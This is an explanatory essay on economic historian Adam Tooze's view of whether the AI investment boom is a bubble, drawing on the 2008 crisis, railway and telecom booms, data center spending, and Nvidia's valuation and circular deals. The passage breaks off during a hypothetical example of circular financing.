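# Adam Tooze on whether the AI boom is a bubble

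## What a bubble is, and what Tooze learned from the 2008 crisis

Adam Tooze is an economic historian at Columbia University and a widely read commentator on the world economy. Since 2025 he has often discussed the boom in artificial intelligence, in which Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and a few other companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers, and share prices have risen along with that spending. Economists disagree on whether the boom is a bubble, partly because they use the word in different ways. Tooze's approach to the question draws on a view of how financial crashes cause damage, which he developed in a history of the 2008 crisis.

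Tooze was born in London, grew up in West Germany, and studied economics at Cambridge before switching to history. In *The crisis whisperer*, a *Guardian* profile, Baird (2026) describes him as a successful but largely unknown academic until 2018, when he published *Crashed: How a Decade of Financial Crises Changed the World*. The book found readers in politics. Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate Democrats, invited him to address the party's senators in 2019 and concluded that next time they should "go big" on public spending.

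His newsletter, *Chartbook*, goes out daily and had more than 160,000 subscribers in English by January 2026. It mixes his own essays with posts called "Top Links", which consist mostly of other people's charts and articles, so a claim that appears in *Chartbook* is not necessarily Tooze's opinion. He also discusses economic news with the journalist Cameron Abadi on the podcast *Ones and Tooze* and writes columns for the *Financial Times*.

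### Bubbles, investment booms and credit bubbles

A bubble is a rise in asset prices beyond what the assets' later earnings can justify, and that continues because buyers expect further rises. An investment boom is a surge of spending on physical capacity such as railway track, cable or data centers. A credit bubble is a bubble that buyers finance by borrowing, so losses pass from owners to lenders.

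Some historians prefer a plainer definition. In *The Bubble Triangle*, the opening chapter of their book *Boom and Bust*, William Quinn and John Turner follow the MIT economic historian Charles Kindleberger in defining a bubble as an "upward price movement over an extended range that then implodes". People using this definition don't have to estimate what an asset is really worth, but they can't be certain of a bubble until it has burst. If a bubble is defined by earnings, they can debate whether one exists before it bursts, but they have to rely on a forecast. Forecasts are especially poor for new technologies, which is one reason Quinn and Turner give for high valuations lasting as long as they do. The economist Eugene Fama thinks the word "bubble" has no agreed meaning and calls it "treacherous".

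Prices can soar while almost nobody builds anything. In *Speculative Manias*, a chapter of his best-known book, Kindleberger describes gold in the 1970s. The price rose more than tenfold in a decade, far faster than consumer prices, and toward the end people were buying gold because its price was rising. By the late 1990s it had lost well over half its peak value. British railways in the early 1830s are an example of building without a bubble. Promoters sold the shares to local merchants and industrialists who expected to benefit from the line and could afford to pay as construction went on. After 1835, by Kindleberger's account, professional promoters, many of them rogues, moved in and sold shares to people who knew much less about what they were buying, so a bubble developed while the investment boom continued.

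A credit bubble is a kind of bubble that can occur without an investment boom. In the 1850s, for example, American farmers mortgaged their farms to buy more land, then mortgaged the new land to buy still more, hoping to sell at a higher price.

The borrowing matters because it changes who bears the loss. Suppose two people each buy an identical warehouse for $1 million. One pays cash, and the other puts in $100,000 and borrows $900,000 from a bank. Then both warehouses fall in value by 30 percent, to $700,000. The cash buyer is $300,000 poorer but still owns the building, and can collect rent and wait for prices to recover. The borrower has lost the whole $100,000. If the borrower defaults, the bank sells the building for $700,000 and is $200,000 short. If the bank funded the loan with $50,000 of its own money and $850,000 from depositors, it loses its $50,000 and the depositors face a loss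 of $150,000.

Borrowing can also raise the price people are willing to pay. Ignoring interest, if the warehouse is as likely to gain 30 percent as to lose it, a cash buyer breaks even on average. A borrower who can walk away from the loan either gains $300,000 or loses $100,000, an average gain of $100,000, and so will bid more than $1 million. Economists call this risk shifting. Caballero's 2026 MIT lecture *Bubbles and Speculation* takes the idea from a model by Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale and describes the usual sequence, in which easy credit feeds a bubble, the bubble bursts, indebted buyers default, and a banking or currency crisis follows.

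Tooze makes the same distinction between two recent American crashes. In a Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview, *The 2008 Financial Crisis Ten Years Later With Adam Tooze*, he compared the bursting of the dot-com bubble in 2000 to a flu and the 2008 crisis to a near-fatal heart attack. He said the first round of losses was probably larger in the dot-com crash, but it fell on pension funds and retirement accounts, whose owners became poorer and spent less, while the 2008 losses fell on banks' balance sheets.

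Earlier bubbles mostly fit this pattern. Kindleberger and Aliber (2005), in *Manias, Panics, and Crashes*, call the American recession of 2001 brief and shallow. But after Japan's property and stock bubbles burst in the early 1990s, Japanese banks lost more than a quarter of a year's GDP. Even in the Great Depression, they write, bad property loans, not the accounts of failed stockbrokers, were the largest single factor in the failure of 4,800 American banks between 1930 and 1933.

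But a stock market bubble can turn into a credit problem. *Awaiting the Crash?*, a polemical 2026 essay in New Left Review, describes one way this can happen. Investors buy shares with money borrowed from their brokers. When prices fall, the brokers demand more collateral, and the investors raise it by selling whatever they can, including assets unrelated to the bubble.

### What a mania leaves behind

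A bubble can be judged by what it leaves behind as well as by the damage it does. Johnson and Novelli (2025), in *AI speculative boom*, start from Kindleberger's book and divide booms into those that build something useful, such as 19th-century railways, and those that do not, such as the Dutch tulip mania or the subprime mortgage lending of the early 2000s. The wording is Johnson and Novelli's, though people often attribute this distinction to Kindleberger. In his own chapter on manias, Kindleberger sorts them more by stage. Buyers first want the asset for its use or income, and later only want to resell it.

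Quinn and Turner give reasons a bubble might do some good. It can draw people into starting companies, and the technology those companies develop can lead to later inventions. It can also fund projects that would have received less money without a bubble. They list railways, bicycles, cars, fiber optics and the internet among the technologies that came with bubbles.

Historians of the British railway mania of the 1840s view it less favourably than people who cite it as a useful bubble. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, put the case for useful manias to several of these historians. Quinn replied that Britain ended up with a very inefficiently designed network because it funded its railways through a bubble, while much of Europe used central planning. The mania did produce railways, but they should be compared with the railways Britain might otherwise have had.

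A technology's usefulness is also a poor guide to who gets hurt. An essay in FA Magazine (2025) distinguishes what investors are betting on from whether the speculation is concentrated in shares or in credit. American railroads in the 1870s were a productive bet, but they were financed dangerously. The failure of the Northern Pacific's banker, Jay Cooke, set off a panic in 1873, though the railroad eventually reached the Pacific coast. Someone could believe that AI will transform the economy and still expect its lenders to lose their money.

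### The argument of *Crashed*

According to Tooze, many economists before 2008 expected a different crisis from the one that happened. The United States was running large trade deficits, and China was accumulating American debt. These economists feared that foreigners would lose confidence and sell their dollars, which would sink the currency and sharply raise interest rates. In a 2018 *Foreign Affairs* essay that condenses the book's argument, Tooze points out that this did not happen. China cut its holdings in the mortgage lenders Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac but bought more US Treasury bonds, and in the fall of 2008 the dollar rose.

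The economists should have been looking at banks rather than countries. In *Crashed*, Tooze replaces national economies with a web of bank balance sheets, which Prospect's review of the book, *How economists predicted the wrong financial crisis*, describes with the quoted phrase "interlocking matrix". He still thinks this way. In *Money and Empire*, a *Chartbook* essay on Kindleberger and his biographer Perry Mehrling, Tooze (2026) contrasts an "island view", in which nations trade with one another, with a networked view, in which money moves across private balance sheets regardless of borders.

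The island view leaves out the kind of risk in this invented example. A bank in Frankfurt borrows $10 billion from American money market funds and uses it to buy American mortgage securities. The money leaves the United States and comes straight back, so net flows between the two countries are zero and the trade figures do not change. But the bank now owns securities that may take decades to pay out, and it owes $10 billion that may fall due next month in dollars, which its own central bank cannot create.

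European banks did this on an enormous scale. They relied on wholesale funding, meaning large short-term loans from other financial institutions, rather than the customer deposits a traditional bank would have used. They got their dollars by borrowing from American lenders, issuing short-term IOUs, and swapping their own currencies for dollars with a promise to swap back. Tooze cites estimates by the Bank for International Settlements that by the end of 2007 they would have needed $1 trillion to $1.2 trillion to cover the gap between their dollar assets and their dollar funding. They also owned 29 percent of the riskier American mortgage securities.

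On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds that held American mortgage assets because it could no longer price them. Wholesale lenders took this as a sign that more banks held bad assets than anyone had understood, and because they could not tell which banks, they stopped lending. Five days later the British lender Northern Rock, which owned no American subprime mortgages but depended on the same lenders, told its regulators that it needed help. Tooze told the Council on Foreign Relations that a bank run is "a matter of your funding, not your investment", and can bring down banks whether or not they invested well. After Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the funding shortage reached General Electric and even Harvard, which both struggled to raise cash.

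Tooze argues that bad mortgages alone would not have caused a worldwide banking crisis, though he does not deny that American mortgage lending was rotten, and in places criminal. American officials feared that European banks, desperate for dollars, would dump their mortgage securities and cause prices to collapse. American banks, which held even more of the same securities, would then have to recognize losses large enough to start a run on them as well.

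The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, broke the chain by lending dollars to foreigners. It let foreign banks use its emergency programs in New York, and European banks took more than half of the $3.3 trillion that one of these programs auctioned. When that wasn't enough, the Fed revived the swap line, an instrument from the 1960s. Tooze explains how one works in Prospect's *Can the world count on "swaps" between central banks* (2020). The Fed gives another central bank dollars in exchange for that bank's currency. The other central bank lends the dollars to its own commercial banks, and after an agreed period the two central banks swap back, with a small margin of interest for the Fed.

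The Fed opened the lines in December 2007, raised the limit to $620 billion, and on October 13, 2008, removed the limit for the major central banks. Tooze puts total lending up to August 2010 at just under $4.5 trillion, counting every loan as if it had run for 28 days. The European Central Bank took $2.5 trillion of that. The total counts a loan again each time the borrower renewed it, so far less was outstanding on any one day. A review of *Crashed* on an LSE blog repeats one European central banker's joke that Europe had become the Fed's thirteenth district, in addition to its twelve regional ones.

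American Affairs' *How the Financial Crisis Did Not Change the World* dismisses much of *Crashed* as a chronology of newspaper headlines with an incomplete grasp of finance. That is hard to reconcile with the book's account of dollar funding, the most technical part of its argument and the part that reviewers praised most. Baird summarizes a more interesting complaint from the Marxist historian Perry Anderson, that Tooze tends to start in the middle of events and leave out a structural explanation of where they came from. This limits what the book can teach about bubbles, because it is very good on how losses spread once prices fall but offers much less help in deciding whether prices are too high to begin with.

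### What 2008 suggests asking of other booms

After reading *Crashed*, someone studying another boom would want to know who has lent the money, in which currency, for how long, and who could step in if the lenders stopped. This list is an interpretation of the book, not Tooze's own. Johnson and Novelli also ask whether debt is paying for a boom, but the history of 2008 shows that the terms of the debt matter too, since the same amount can be harmless or disastrous depending on them.

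The dot-com bubble looks fairly mild when judged by such questions. Most of the people who lost money had bought shares. Shareholders cannot demand repayment, so there was no run. A central bank can lend in place of frightened lenders, but it cannot make a failed company earn money, so there was also little a rescuer could do.

The banks that got into trouble in 2008 had borrowed from institutions that could withdraw their money within days or weeks, and had used it to hold assets that would take years to pay out. European banks had the further problem that they needed dollars. The European Central Bank could create any amount of euros, but it had to get dollars from the Fed.

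Tooze himself raises the question of who can step in. The Fed's help in 2008 was selective. Fourteen central banks had access to its swap lines, the Treasury and the State Department had to approve each one, and the Fed turned down at least two others that applied. China had no swap line, and in 2020 Tooze called the missing link between the Fed and the Chinese central bank the basic fault line of the system. In his 2018 essay he doubted that the Fed would have as much freedom to act next time, and thought the next crisis would probably begin in emerging markets, quite possibly in China.

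Tooze was wrong about where the next great scare would occur. It came in March 2020 with the pandemic, in the market for US government debt, and the Fed did act, using swap lines among other tools. Tooze (2026), in *"Apocalypse Now" in the Treasury Market?*, still calls that episode the most underrated shock in modern financial history, and he returned to it in August 2026 because bond markets were again under strain. His doubt about politics has held up better. According to Asia Times, open questioning of the Fed's reliability as a source of dollars began in March 2025, after Washington and its allies had quarreled over NATO, Ukraine and trade. That month, a think tank's report to the European Parliament considered a scenario in which access to the swap lines became political.

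## Is the AI boom a bubble? Tooze's answer and the comparison with past manias

Tooze has called the AI boom one of the largest investment booms in history and asked whether it rests on hype, but he has been wary of calling it a bubble. Neither his *Chartbook* essay *Malign coincidence* (September 2025) nor his *Against historic normalization* (2026) contains the word.

He and Abadi began a podcast series on AI in September 2025 by claiming that AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that, like electricity, raises productivity across the economy for many years. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and their Federal Reserve colleagues (2026) say such technologies spread widely, lead to further inventions and keep improving. They think AI fits, although its effect on productivity so far looks small. Tooze attributes the bolder idea that AI may resemble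 the printing press to "pundits". Even if they are right, AI shares could still be overpriced.

*Malign coincidence* appeared a few days after the series began. Most of it concerns the alliance between technology companies and the Trump administration. Tooze credits the *Economist* with the point about the boom's historic size, and adds that no other boom in the West rivals the investment behind China's growth. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had talked casually about misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars, and Tooze warns that he may come to regret this attitude. "What if the hyperscaling is hype?" Tooze asks. He also wonders what would happen if the companies faced another shock like the one in January 2025, when a cheap model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek alarmed investors.

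Tooze is blunter about Palantir, which sells data and AI software, and calls its overvaluation "an incredible artefact of our times". A month later Thornhill (2025), in *AI's double bubble trouble*, reported that Palantir's shares cost 225 times its expected annual earnings, the highest ratio in the S&P 500. If profits stayed at that level, a buyer would need 225 years to earn back the price. Tooze is judging price against earnings here, as the earnings definition of a bubble requires, but only for one company.

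In the February 2026 piece *Is This What an Economic Bubble Looks Like?*, Abadi (2026) asked Tooze which earlier businesses had invested on the scale of the AI boom. Tooze compared the AI companies' planned spending of $650 billion with a US economy of $30 trillion, which makes it about 2 percent of GDP. He said this was in the range of earlier American technology booms, but slightly below the 19th-century railways and further below wartime spending or Japanese real estate in the 1980s. He called the increase "a major jolt to the U.S. economy in a positive sense".

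Others judge the question by the size of the spending alone. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Thompson in March 2026 that AI is a bubble because it is probably one of the five largest capex bubbles in history. That argument is circular. Heavy spending shows an investment boom, but whether the boom is also a bubble depends on what the data centers will earn.

By the fall, Tooze sounded more worried. In *Top Links 1267 Cracks in the AI boom*, a newsletter of links, Tooze (2026) recommended an article on those cracks by the economist Dario Perkins as "great as always", though the argument is Perkins's.

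### How much the companies are spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend the $650 billion in 2026, according to figures in ZNetwork. They spent $150 billion in 2022 and $360 billion in 2025. Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026) reported in December that their plans for 2026 had risen above $740 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, adds Oracle and expects more than $800 billion, which for the first time would exceed the cash the five companies' operations bring in. Using Tooze's GDP figure of $30 trillion, the four companies' plans now come to about 2.5 percent of GDP and the five companies' plans to about 2.7 percent, though both would be slightly lower using this year's larger GDP.

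These ratios are rough, because the companies' budgets include spending abroad, such as on Meta's data center in Ireland, while GDP covers only the United States. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, avoids this problem in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) by counting spending in the United States on data centers and the equipment inside them, whoever pays for it. He puts this at about 2.5 percent of GDP, or $840 billion a year. Americans were already buying servers long before ChatGPT, so only the spending above the 2015–2022 trend, about 1.3 percent of GDP, is new.

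Van Nieuwerburgh's widely quoted figure of 3.6 percent is a forecast. It assumes that the United States completes data centers with 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032, at about $41 billion per gigawatt. Those data centers would cost $7.5 trillion. The forecast total is $10.3 trillion, mainly because it includes money spent before 2032 on projects that open later. In September Tooze included a *Wall Street Journal* report of this estimate in *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (2026), another of his collections of links, which takes the phrase in its title from the newspaper.

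### Railways and fiber

British railway construction peaked in 1847 at roughly 7 percent of national income, a far larger share than AI companies have spent. Individual investors put up much of the money by buying shares, and many shareholders lost heavily. The trains kept running, though Quinn has criticized the network as badly planned. Krugman (2025), in *Technology Bubbles*, points out that the enthusiasts were right about the technology, but that a technology can transform an economy without making money for the companies that build it.

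American railroads depended more on lenders. Companies raised more than three-quarters of the money for the railroad boom by selling bonds, and the network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872, according to Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*. Liaquat Ahamed is a former investment manager who has written a book about the crash of 1873. A railroad could skip a dividend and survive, but it could go bankrupt if it missed its interest payments. By the fall of 1872, barely 100 of some 350 railroad companies were paying dividends. Rivals had built duplicate lines, many through thinly populated states with little traffic.

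Jay Cooke had promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, but by early 1873 he had raised $14 million. War between France and Prussia had unsettled the European investors on whom American railroads relied, so Cooke began putting his own bank's money into the line. His depositors could withdraw that money at any time, while the railroad would take years to pay. On September 18 the big New York banks refused to lend him any more, and his bank closed. The stock exchange suspended trading for ten days, and within two years a third of American railroad bonds had stopped paying interest. Smaller railroad booms in 1881 and 1893 also ended in busts, but the railroads supported American growth for half a century.

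The telecom companies of the late 1990s borrowed heavily too. Their share of newly issued American high-yield bonds, the debt of riskier companies, rose from about 15 percent in 1997 toward half in 2000, according to a research note by Colter Lewis (2026). They owed about $1 trillion when the crash came. The World Bank counts 23 bankruptcies, ending with WorldCom in 2002, then the largest in American history. The fiber remained after its owners failed. Many of the original backers never made a profit, according to an article from Duke University, but their spending made internet access much cheaper.

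IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) contrasts the fiber builders with today's technology giants, which generate far more cash. That difference was more reassuring in 2025 than it is now that the giants' capital spending is overtaking their cash. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) also describes this shift from cash to debt.

Comparisons of size depend heavily on what each author counts:

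| Boom | Measure | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | Average investment, 1865–1890 (Van Nieuwerburgh) | 2.4% |
| Railroads | Peak year, early 1870s (Ahamed) | nearly 5% |
| Telecom | Average investment, 1996–2003 (Van Nieuwerburgh) | 0.8% |
| Telecom | Companies' capex in 2000, about $120 billion (Colter Lewis) | about 1.2% |
| Telecom and other IT | All IT investment at its peak around 2000 (Ahamed) | nearly 5% |
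| AI | Four companies' worldwide plans for 2026, as of February (Abadi) | 2.2% |
| AI | US data centers and equipment, late 2026 (Furman) | about 2.5% |
| AI | The part of that spending above trend (Furman) | 1.3% |
| AI | Forecast average, 2025–2032 (Van Nieuwerburgh) | 3.6% |

Van Nieuwerburgh's averages suggest that the AI boom will be more than four times the size of the telecom boom. Comparing Furman's 2.5 percent with Ahamed's figure for all IT investment would make it seem half the size, but Furman himself finds that data center spending has already passed the telecom and fiber boom. Tooze's February ranking still holds if AI spending is compared with the railroads' peak, but AI spending has now caught up with the railroads' average.

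Van Nieuwerburgh's comparison also favors AI because the railroad average includes the lean years after 1873, while the AI forecast assumes that construction continues until 2032. If the boom collapsed in 2027, the AI average would be well below 3.6 percent.

Technology booms that need a physical buildout often end in a bust. In *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, Warren and Gildea (2026) report Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies, which found about 200 such booms. Three in four ended in a bust, and share prices in those busts fell by a median of 58 percent within three years of their peak.

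### What an AI bust would leave behind

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, welcomes bubbles because they draw money into new technology and infrastructure. "Bubbles are great. May the bubbles continue," he told Thornhill, though he does not expect today's AI companies to go bust as some telecom builders did. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2026) argues that data centers "are not going away" even if AI companies are overvalued, and compares them to the excess fiber of the 1990s, which later carried YouTube and Netflix.

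But most of the money in an AI data center goes on computers. In Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft, a large campus costs $8.2 billion, of which $2.2 billion is for the building, $0.4 billion for power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for chips and other computing equipment. Fiber could lie unused for years and still work when customers arrived, but an idle chip loses value as better ones come out. The technology analysts Azeem Azhar and Nathan Warren, cited by Thornhill, estimate that chips remain useful for the most advanced work for about three years. They put short-lived assets at only a third of AI capital spending, about half of Van Nieuwerburgh's share for computing equipment. By either estimate, a large part of the investment has to pay for itself quickly.

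Companies' reported profits depend on how long they assume the chips will last. If the owner of that $5.6 billion of equipment spreads the cost over six years, it deducts about $0.9 billion a year from profits, compared with almost $1.9 billion a year over three years. The investor Michael Burry, who bet against American mortgages before 2008, finds it suspicious that technology companies have lengthened these periods. The market strategist Ed Yardeni disagrees. In a note quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that the United States had as many as 4,000 data centers in 2021 and that many still run on their original chips.

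Both could be right, because a chip that is too slow to train the newest model may still answer simple questions, though probably for less money. But Yardeni's evidence comes from years when demand was growing. After a bust, owners of old chips would compete with owners of newer chips who were desperate for customers.

The buildings would last longer, but they can become outdated too. A rack of conventional servers used 5 to 10 kilowatts, while a current AI rack can use well over 100, and Van Nieuwerburgh notes that many older data centers would need extensive refitting to house one. If racks change that much again, today's buildings may need the same refitting. Power lines and grid connections look most likely to remain useful, but they account for only about a twentieth of the cost. Infrastructure can also become obsolete while it still works. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) notes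 that railroads made earlier canals redundant, and suggests that a better technology could do the same to today's language models.

The argument that overbuilding is useful is therefore weaker for AI than for railways or fiber. A bust would still leave cheap computing for a few years, along with trained engineers and whatever researchers had discovered by then.

### A stimulus that mostly goes abroad

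When Abadi asked whether the spending amounted to a fiscal stimulus, Tooze said that was "the right way of thinking about it". In Keynesian economics, investment and government spending both add demand to the economy. An electrician who wires a data center spends their wages at other businesses, just as one on a government project would.

Furman estimated the effect with the Federal Reserve staff's model of the American economy. He started with the spending above trend, 1.3 percent of GDP, and assumed that three-quarters of it buys imports. The import share is close to 90 percent for computers and about 10 percent for construction. Imports don't count toward GDP because they are produced abroad, so only about 0.3 percent of GDP remains as American production. The full simulation also allows for higher interest rates, which discourage homebuilding. It still shows a gain of about 0.3 percent,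 with unemployment about 0.1 percentage point lower than it would have been.

The stock market has added about as much again, because people spend more when their shares rise in value. With this effect included, the gain in GDP is about 0.6 percent.

So Tooze is right about the kind of effect, but "major jolt" looks too strong for the United States. Companies can spend 2 percent of GDP on data centers without making GDP close to 2 percent larger, and much of the stimulus goes to the countries that make the chips and servers. Furman stresses that this is one model. It leaves out any productivity gains from AI, and the true import share may be higher than he assumed, which would make the effect even smaller.

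In the model, a bust is a boom in reverse. If data center spending fell back and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year, which is far from a recession.

### Ahamed's warning from 1873

Ahamed is more frightened. He worries that builders who depend on outside money can lose it suddenly, for reasons that have little to do with their technology, as Cooke did after the Franco-Prussian War. He doesn't dispute the value of railroads or AI.

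Until recently, he writes, investors thought AI was safe from this because rich companies were paying out of their profits. He thinks two things have changed. The companies keep raising their spending plans, because each believes the winners will earn enormous rewards, and they now need to borrow. War in the Middle East has also pushed up long-term interest rates and threatens the supply of money from the Gulf. He concludes that it would not take much to cause a crisis of confidence like that of 1873. A model that treats busts as booms in reverse can easily miss such a crisis.

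Since June, AI companies have fared better in one respect than Ahamed feared. He thought one of the original AI startups might run out of money before meeting its investment goals, but in November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, according to Global Rift, after reporting a net loss of $104 billion in nine months. Investors were still willing to buy shares in a company with very large losses, though Cooke had also found buyers easily until the mood changed.

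The parallel is also weaker on demand. Many railroads of the 1870s ran through places with few passengers and little freight, whereas AI companies have paying customers. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service. That ratio would be lower if chips wore out faster than they assume. To cover the cost of the data centers companies have committed to for the next two years, revenue would have to grow 64 percent a year, to about 2.7 times its present level.

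### Tooze's doubts about analogies

In October 2026 Tooze criticized the very habit of looking to history for guidance. *Against historic normalization* argues that people facing uncertainty tend to choose comparisons with a comforting ending, often without stating it. People who warn of a new fascism know that the old one lost, and those who speak of a second Cold War remember that the West won the first. Tooze accepts that such stories can rally people, but thinks they lead us to underestimate the danger and, above all, how new our situation is.

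He was following up a *Financial Times* column in which he rejected the comparison between the AI race and the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb. He writes that the bomb's makers were "ascetic" scientists working for a government, while AI runs on "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". He also repeats a colleague's remark that stopping the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market.

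Tooze doesn't attack the comparison with railways. His objection to the Manhattan Project comparison could even be a reason to prefer it, since Cooke's Northern Pacific had plenty of greed and improvised finance. But the railway story often has the kind of ending he distrusts. The Taipei Times article relies on the idea that investors may have overpaid but everyone else keeps the infrastructure. Even Ahamed, who wants to alarm his readers, tells long-term investors to take comfort from the railroads' survival. The short life of AI chips is a good reason to doubt that the AI boom will end this way.

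The criticism mostly doesn't apply to Tooze's own comparison in February, because he used railways to judge how much companies were spending and didn't suggest that AI would end the same way. But comparing construction budgets doesn't measure how dangerous AI is, and by October he was counting it among "world-threatening technologies".

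## Nvidia's market value and the circular deals of 2025

Much of the money companies spend on AI data centers ends up with Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips. Its market capitalization, or share price times the number of shares, has become a popular measure of the boom's size.

Nvidia's market value depends on the price agreed on by the latest buyers and sellers. The calculation applies that price to all of the company's roughly 24 billion shares, though only a small fraction change hands on a given day. On November 23, 2026, the shares rose 31.5 percent, the biggest one-day gain since 2003 (Xinhua, *Huang's Nvidia return lifts markets, raises governance concerns*, 2026). The board had brought back its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned 11 days earlier (Huamani and Madhani, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, Associated Press, 2026). The rise added nearly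 $1 trillion to Nvidia's market value (Hilotin, *Nvidia stock surges 31% as Jensen Huang returns as CEO*, 2026). None of this increase was money paid to Nvidia, because it came from investors becoming willing to pay more for a claim on the company's future profits.

For the same reason, it is misleading to say that a company worth $5 trillion is "bigger" than a country with a GDP of $4 trillion. GDP is a flow, the value of what a country produces in one year, and the country will produce about as much again the next year. Market capitalization is a stock, a single price for all the profits investors expect a company ever to make. Comparing the two is like comparing the price of one person's house with another person's salary. Nvidia's profit over the past year is also a flow, and at about $226 billion it equals about 0.75 percent of US GDP.

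### Nvidia and Cisco

Nvidia's market value first reached $1 trillion in 2023. In October 2025 it became the first company to reach $5 trillion (Tully, 2025, *Nvidia looked invincible. Now it’s showing cracks*). A year later it was close to $6 trillion (Bloomberg, 2026, *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value*). Then AI shares fell across the market, and in November Nvidia had its longest slide since 2008 (Dina, 2026, *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008*). The size of the rebound on November 23 implies that the company's value had fallen to about $3 trillion and recovered to about $4 trillion.

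Its profits grew faster than its share price. Dividing market value by the profit of the latest four reported quarters gives the price-earnings ratio:

| Date | Market value | Profit, latest four quarters | Price-earnings ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | $5 trillion | $87 billion | 58 |
| Early October 2026 | nearly $6 trillion | $193 billion | 31 |
| November 23, 2026 | about $4 trillion | $226 billion | 18 |

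The profits come from Tully, from Fortune (2026) and from Nvidia's own results.

Cisco, which made the equipment that directs internet traffic, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000, when its shares cost well over 100 times its yearly earnings. They lost more than 80 percent of their value by 2002 and took about 25 years to regain their peak. At that peak price, Cisco's profits had to multiply for a buyer to earn even an ordinary return. Someone who buys Nvidia at 18 times earnings mainly needs its profits to last. The criticism that share prices are too high relative to earnings therefore applies much more to Cisco in 2000, or to Palantir today, than to Nvidia.

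But investors can't tell from the ratio whether the earnings will last. Cisco earned about $2.7 billion in its 2000 financial year and lost about $1 billion in the next, after telecom companies stopped buying. If Nvidia's profits fell by two-thirds, a market value of $4 trillion would be 53 times earnings instead of 18. A low ratio may even mean that investors already expect profits to fall.

Some of those profits come from the boom in other companies' shares. Nvidia reported $23.7 billion in gains on its shareholdings in the six months to July 2026. Without such gains the ratio would be about 20, not a big difference. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator, is also looking into Nvidia's accounting. The inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*.

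Tooze wrote about these weeks on November 25. In *Recursively accelerating accumulation* (2026), he says the upheaval at Nvidia at first "confirmed growing anxiety about the prospects of the massively capitalized AI boom". He contrasts this with the company's record revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to October, twice as much as a year earlier. The revenue is good evidence that customers want chips but weaker evidence that they can keep paying for them, because some get part of their money from Nvidia.

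### The deals

In a circular deal, a supplier funds, guarantees or gives shares to a customer that buys from it, directly or through a third company. In *Alien v. Predator or MAGA meets AI*, an essay for the 250th anniversary of the United States, Tooze (2026) writes that the AI firms at the core of the boom are engaged in "massive amounts of circular financing". He makes the point in one sentence of a long essay and doesn't name a deal or give a figure. He seems not to have analysed any single deal in detail.

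In the fall Tooze shared other people's work on the subject, for example in *Top Links 1274 AI & recycled capex* (2026). The Perkins article he had recommended a week earlier acknowledges that AI revenue is rising rapidly and that demand for computing is "off the scale", but still questions the revenue.

The best-known deals date from 2025. They involve Nvidia, its rival AMD, Oracle, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), and CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency miner that rents out data centers full of Nvidia chips.

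| Deal | What each side promised | Binding in 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia–OpenAI | Nvidia would buy up to $100 billion of OpenAI's shares in stages, and OpenAI would install Nvidia systems | No, a letter of intent |
| OpenAI–Oracle | OpenAI would pay about $300 billion for computing capacity, and Oracle would buy chips to supply it | Yes |
| AMD–OpenAI | OpenAI would buy 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, and AMD would give it warrants for up to 160 million shares | Yes, but OpenAI gets the shares only if it meets conditions |
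| Nvidia–CoreWeave | Nvidia bought $250 million of shares and agreed to take up to $6.3 billion of computing capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell | Yes |
| OpenAI–CoreWeave | OpenAI would pay $22.4 billion for computing over about five years | Yes |

The AMD deal, which also features in Bloomberg's *The AI Deals Raising Fears of a New Tech Bubble*, differs from the others because it gives OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy AMD shares at a fixed price, in this case one cent each. OpenAI earns the warrants in batches as it buys chips and as AMD's share price rises, and it gets the last batch only if the price reaches $600. At that price the whole package would be worth $96 billion. AMD is in effect discounting its chips and paying for the discount with its own shares, so its existing shareholders bear the cost.

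Nvidia's plan with OpenAI was the largest of the deals in which a supplier funded its customer. Tully describes ten stages, each adding a gigawatt of data centers at a cost of about $50 billion. For each stage, Nvidia would put in $10 billion and OpenAI would have to find $40 billion. About $30 billion of each $50 billion would go on Nvidia's chips. OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025 on revenue of $4.3 billion, so it would probably have had to borrow most of its share.

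### Following $10 billion around the circle

In a hypothetical circular deal, a chip maker pays $10 billion for new shares in a cloud company, which spends all of it on the chip maker's chips. The chips cost $2.5 billion to make, so the chip maker's gross margin on the sale is 75%, roughly the same as Nvidia's.

The chip maker has its $10 billion back but has spent $2.5 billion on production, so it ends up with $2.5 billion less cash. It still reports revenue of $10 billion and, ignoring overheads and tax, a profit of $7.5 billion. It also now owns a $10 billion stake in its customer. If investors expect the same profit every year and pay 20 times earnings, they add $150 billion to the chip maker's market value.

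Suppose businesses then pay the cloud company $6 billion a year for computing that costs $1 billion a year to run. After three years it has $15 billion, enough to replace its chips and have $5 billion left. End users are now paying for the chips, the chip maker's stake is probably worth more than it cost, and its investment has helped a good business start sooner.

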